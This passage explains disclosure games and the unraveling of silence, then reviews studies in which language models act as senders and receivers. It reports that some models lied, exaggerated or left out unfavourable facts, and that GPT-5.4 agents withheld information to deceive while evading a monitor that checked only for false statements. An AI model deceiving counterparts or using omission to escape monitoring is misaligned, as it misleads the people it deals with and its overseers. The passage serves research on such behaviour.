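If the number is *b* and the guess is *a*, the receiver earns 110 − 20|*b* − *a*|<sup>1.4</sup> points and the sender earns 110 − 20(5 − *a*)<sup>1.4</sup>. The receiver therefore wants to guess correctly, while the sender wants a high guess whatever the number is. A guess of 5 earns the sender 110 points, a guess of 3 earns them 57, and a guess of 1 loses them 29. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher reports it, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

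The 324 subjects, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Jin and colleagues divided them into three groups. One group kept the same roles and got no feedback. Another switched roles at random, also without feedback. The third switched roles and learned the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

| | Same role, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
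|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but their guesses were still too high. A receiver who ignored silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. Without feedback, receivers' guesses were about 60% of the way from 3 down to the true average of silent senders' numbers.

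Senders understood quite well how receivers read silence. After the 45 rounds, senders in the first group estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, which was almost exactly right, so withholding a 2 was a sensible response to receivers' behavior. Receivers understood senders less well. In the first group, they thought that 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had. In the groups that switched roles, people reported most of their own 3s as senders but underestimated, as receivers, how often others did.

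Neither carelessness nor kindness towards senders seems to explain the high guesses. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten for one extra decision, receivers still lost about 9% of the most they could have expected to earn, not significantly less than before. In further sessions at New York University, 26 of the 212 subjects guessed again in a situation where a low guess would not hurt any sender, and Jin and colleagues found that their guesses rose slightly, if anything. Doubling the range of numbers to ten did not remove the error either. Receivers then guessed 3.42 on average after a silence, when the true average was 2.62.

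### How much credulity stops the unraveling

The van market shows why this degree of credulity matters. Suppose a share *n* of buyers ignore silence and value any van without proof at €3,000, while the rest value it correctly, and the price is the average of all their estimates. If owners of grade 1 and grade 2 vans stay silent, a van without proof sells for

(1 − *n*) × €1,500 + *n* × €3,000 = €1,500 + *n* × €1,500

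If *n* is above one third, this is more than €2,000, so the owner of a grade 2 van has no reason to show the certificate. The owner of a grade 3 van still has a reason to show it, because if the owners of grade 1 to 3 vans all stayed silent, the price would be €2,000 + *n* × €1,000, which is below €3,000 unless every buyer ignores silence.

The receivers without feedback guessed as if *n* were about 0.4, and senders behaved roughly as this calculation predicts, hiding most of their 2s and reporting most of their 3s. Jin and colleagues' own estimates also allow for confusion and kindness, and are less precise. In those estimates, the weight on naive beliefs is between 4% and 59% for receivers without feedback and between 0.1% and 14% for those with it. Most individual receivers were close to either fully naive or not naive at all.

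The same calculation for the drug firms, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, gives a cut-off of

*T* = *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*T*/2, so *T* = *n*/(1 + *n*)

In Dye's model the cut-off was √*q*/(1 + √*q*), where *q* is the share of firms without results. If 40% of investors are credulous, firms with results therefore hide them as often as they would in Dye's model if 16% of firms had none. In both cases about 29% of firms with results stay silent, and silent firms sell for about €29 million. That price equals the silent firms' average value in Dye's model, but it is twice their average value when 40% of investors are credulous.

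Favourable public information can make silence more attractive. Suppose the vans come from a reputable maker, and credulous buyers value one without proof at €4,000 instead of €3,000. If vans offered without proof are still equally likely to be grade 1 or 2, the owner of a grade 2 van can now profit from silence when only a fifth of buyers are credulous. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, found this effect in a laboratory experiment that gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's secret. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers' guesses when senders stayed silent moved towards the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it then influenced receivers but was too imprecise to replace what senders would have disclosed.

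### Learning from mistakes

Feedback on each guess largely stopped receivers from being too credulous. With feedback, their average guess after a silence fell from 2.19 in the first 15 rounds to 1.50 in the last 15, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time, and senders began to report their 2s more often. In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, receivers guessed about 0.5 too high in the first 15 rounds and 0.6 too high in the last 15.

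Jin and colleagues showed players in the other two groups how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, then had them play five more rounds. These general statistics did not significantly change the players' guesses after a silence.

Many buyers get little useful feedback. Jin and colleagues point out that people soon notice whether a cereal is crunchy, but not how much fat is in a salad dressing or how clean a restaurant's kitchen is. A tenant's delegate that rents a flat without seeing the heating bills will discover the cost by the end of the winter, but one that turns the flat down will never know whether it was too suspicious.

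Evidence from cinemas agrees with the laboratory results. Film companies sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that these films tended to be worse, and that audiences did not fully take this into account, although the practice was publicly known and they could have learned from experience.

An older laboratory study reached the opposite result. In 1989 Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey had subjects bid for items whose sellers could either reveal the quality or make buyers bid blind. Both the quality of the items sold blind and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. The buyers competed with one another, and Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases. Bidders may also have learned quickly, because they lost money when they overpaid for a poor item.

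All these receivers had to interpret silence about a single fact. But *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that senders often have verifiable information about several attributes.

### Language models that claim, check and omit

A delegate usually has many facts to choose from but can prove only some. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models in this situation with a game called MixTalk. One model plays the sender and another the receiver in one of three settings: a job application, a medical insurance claim or the sale of a used car.

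An episode runs as follows:

1. The sender sees the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them. For a car these include the service record and the mechanical condition, but not the fuel economy on the road.
2. The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about and what values to claim. It pays a fee for each claim and can add a short written statement.
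3. The receiver can pay to check a few claims, at most two to four in the small games and three to eight in the large ones. Some checks are unreliable.
4. The receiver estimates all the attributes, including those the sender left out.

The receiver's payoff is the accuracy of its estimates minus what it spends on checks. For some attributes the sender also gains from an accurate estimate, while for others it gains from a higher one. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion and still pays its fees. Both models are told these rules, each other's incentives and how the attributes are related.

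Mahmud and colleagues tested five models in both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing. They rated each model in each role relative to the others, with higher ratings for better results. The ratings below combine the small and large games, and the accuracy and spending figures come only from the small games.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks |
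|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

Across all five models, rank as a sender is almost unrelated to rank as a receiver. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but GPT-4.1-mini was the worst in both roles, and only the other four models fit that pattern.

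Unlike in the game with five numbers, the receivers' ratings here mainly reflect how much they spent on checks, because the models' accuracy was nearly the same. GPT-4.1-mini judged about as well as GPT-5-mini but spent almost four times as much. Mahmud and colleagues later gave Grok 4.1 Fast a summary of how often the best receivers had made checks. Its payoff in the large games rose by 6.5%, mostly because it spent less. The summary did not include anything about how to interpret an omission.

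The models behaved differently as senders. Kimi K2 Thinking lied and exaggerated a lot, which worked in the small games but led to more penalties in the large ones. GPT-4.1-mini never lied, but the attributes it left out made up more than half of the total importance weight. Gemini 3 Flash also left out a lot, and Mahmud and colleagues think this made receivers suspicious and hurt its results. But its written statements were also much less convincing than those of the other models, so omission may not have been the main reason.

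Mahmud and colleagues tested how the ability to check claims affects behaviour by having Grok 4.1 Fast, as the sender, play GPT-5-mini, as the receiver, under three sets of rules. When claims cost nothing and the receiver could not check them, the sender lied and exaggerated much more than in the normal game. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender disclosed, the sender almost never lied and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw these true values and least accurate when it could check nothing.

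The receiver also became more pessimistic about omitted attributes as claims became harder to check. In theory, the reverse should happen, because silence is most suspicious when the sender could easily have proved a good value. But this comparison involves only one pair of models, and the sender omitted different things under each set of rules, so it is weak evidence about how models reason.

### Did the models treat omissions as bad news?

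Mahmud and colleagues come close to answering this with a measure they call pessimism. For each attribute the sender left out, they subtract the receiver's estimate from the average value the receiver would expect beforehand, then multiply the difference by the attribute's importance to the receiver. They then add up the results. A score of zero means that, overall, the receiver estimated the omitted attributes at their usual average, as if silence carried no information.

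The scores ranged from about 0.10 to −0.02. These look close to zero, which suggests that the models hardly treated omission as bad news. That is an inference from the published scores, since Mahmud and colleagues did not set out to test unraveling.

The scores are hard to compare because they depend on how much senders left out. In the small games, senders omitted an average of about 28% of the attributes, weighted by importance. If values run from 0 to 1 and average one half, a receiver that assumed the worst about every omission would score only about 0.14. Then Grok 4.1 Fast's score of 0.10 would indicate strong skepticism, and GPT-4.1-mini's 0.03 only slight skepticism. If values instead run on the original scale from 0 to 4, both scores would be small.

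In the large games, senders omitted about 59%, so a fully skeptical receiver would score about 0.30 on the same assumptions. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00, so they seem to have ignored silence almost completely when there were 24 attributes.

Ignoring silence is not necessarily a mistake in MixTalk, because the game gives senders several innocent reasons for it:

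- **Claims cost money.** A sender may leave out a good value because the fee is more than the claim would bring in, like the drug firms that found proof too expensive.
- **Attributes are correlated.** A car's service record says something about its reliability, so a receiver may estimate an omitted attribute from the ones it has seen.
- **The sender sometimes wants the receiver to know the truth.** An omission then gives no reason to suspect a low value.
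- **The sender can explain itself.** The instructions told senders to give plausible reasons for omissions, such as privacy or a document that wasn't ready yet.

The scores also don't show whether the receivers were right. Jin and colleagues could compare the average guess after a silence with the average number that senders had hidden. A similar comparison for MixTalk would need the true average of the omitted attributes, grouped by what the sender wanted the receiver to believe.

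### Tests of newer models

The five models in MixTalk date from 2025, and their developers have since released successors. Several studies from 2026 test newer models or examine related behaviour, but none isolates how a model interprets another party's decision to withhold proof.

Some of this work studies claims made without proof. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, play a consultant who wants to spend somewhat more than the client does. In theory, such a consultant can convey only a few broad ranges. Almost all the models instead stated the true figure plus their own bias. For example, with a range of €150,000 and a bias of €6,000, a consultant would ask for €58,500 when the true figure was €52,500.

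A client who knows the bias can deduct it and learn the exact need, so the exaggeration gains the consultant nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the best equilibrium has, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. They could be vague, but rarely were without this information. If delegates reveal this much by default, their silence may often reflect an instruction rather than a bad fact.

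*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reports an experiment in which four small open models played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a short message before each round. The models switched between their two possible actions in 64% of rounds without messages and 19% with them, and they earned more on average when they had messages. But the players had no private facts to prove, and the experimenters decided whether messages were possible, so no player had to interpret another's silence.

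Other studies test how models handle the evidence they receive. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play a court hearing the prosecution's evidence in old London criminal trials. Large models changed their estimates of guilt roughly as Bayes' rule requires, while small ones did so less reliably. The court eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment did not test what a model would infer from a missing witness. Large models could also follow other updating rules when the prompt spelled them out, which suggests that a principal might be able to tell its delegate how to treat silence.

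In *Source Preference in the Wild (2026)*, five models chose between two products whose descriptions gave no price. They picked the one from a favoured source in 69% to 96% of cases. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both descriptions, every model chose the favoured source less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The models therefore seem to have judged the missing price partly by what they expected of the source. Silence that would count against an unknown seller might not hurt a trusted one, much as a favourable public signal protected silent senders in Chen and Jin's experiment. But the researchers had removed the prices, so no seller had chosen to withhold them.

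Models seem to use silence when they have something to hide. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents built on GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources. The prompts did not mention deception. In 61% to 93% of the rounds where an agent had privately planned to deceive, it withheld information and sent no deceptive message. A monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed the withholding.

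Newer models also differ in how they use the information they have. When Erdogan and colleagues revealed all the relevant facts to agents trading with one another, GPT-6 Sol's gains from trade fell while GPT-6 Luna's rose. A result from one model may therefore not hold for another, even one from the same developer. Because the experimenters disclosed the facts, the agents again had no silence to interpret.

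### What a clean test would need

The game with five numbers would be a good starting point for testing delegates. The sender should be able to prove a single fact for free, and the receiver should know this. The sender should always want the receiver's estimate to be higher, and should be able to send nothing, without an excuse. The researchers would record the receiver's estimate and the true average of the facts that senders withheld.

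A good score in this game would not prove that a model can reason about silence. It may have read about unraveling during training, and it could get the right answer by always assuming the worst. Researchers could detect this by changing what silence should mean. The drug firms give exact predictions, if scripted senders follow the cut-offs from the earlier models:

| Situation | Correct value of a silent firm | Estimate if the receiver ignores silence | Estimate if it always assumes the worst |
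|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm has results and proof is free | €0 | €50m | €0 |
| A quarter of firms have no results | €33.3m | €50m | €0 |
| Every firm has results and proof costs €10m | €10m | €50m | €0 |

A receiver that reasons well should get all three right. Another version could hide a figure that favors the sender when it is low, such as the rate of side effects. A skeptical receiver would then assume a high number, and a model that had only learned to guess low would fail. A later stage should replace the scripted senders with language models, because the right interpretation of silence depends on what real senders do. If a sender withholds facts out of habit, the receiver would be wrong to assume the worst.

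The effect of feedback on language models needs a separate test. People learned to distrust silence when they saw the result of each guess, but a model that starts every negotiation afresh learns nothing from earlier ones unless someone gives it a record of them. The test could compare models given no record, models given a summary of past disclosures, and models given a full list of past guesses and true values. Only detailed feedback clearly helped people, but a model may be better than people at using a summary.

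The researchers would also have to tell deliberate silence from a technical failure. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined game experiments in which a limit on reply length had caused some models to return empty answers. The software had replaced these with fixed moves, so the results described choices the models never made. In a disclosure experiment, an empty answer would look exactly like a decision to withhold proof.

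Their audit also found that the original experiments had compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. The correct equilibrium rate of bluffing was two thirds, not 34%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had a similar problem with their first analysis, which used software that misclassified GPT-5.5's messages. The model had often stated the seven correct ranges to six decimal places, but the software counted only two. Researchers who test silence should therefore publish the raw messages, so that others can check how the software classified them.

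Finally, the test should include delegates with different instructions. A receiver could face one sender told to get the best price, one told to protect its principal's privacy and one whose instructions are unknown. Silence from the first sender should lower the receiver's estimate most. Silence from the second should hardly matter, provided the receiver knows about the privacy instruction and the principal gave it before learning the fact. Bottazzi and Park found with enclaves that models can respond to the same evidence in opposite ways, so each model that might act as a delegate would need its own test.
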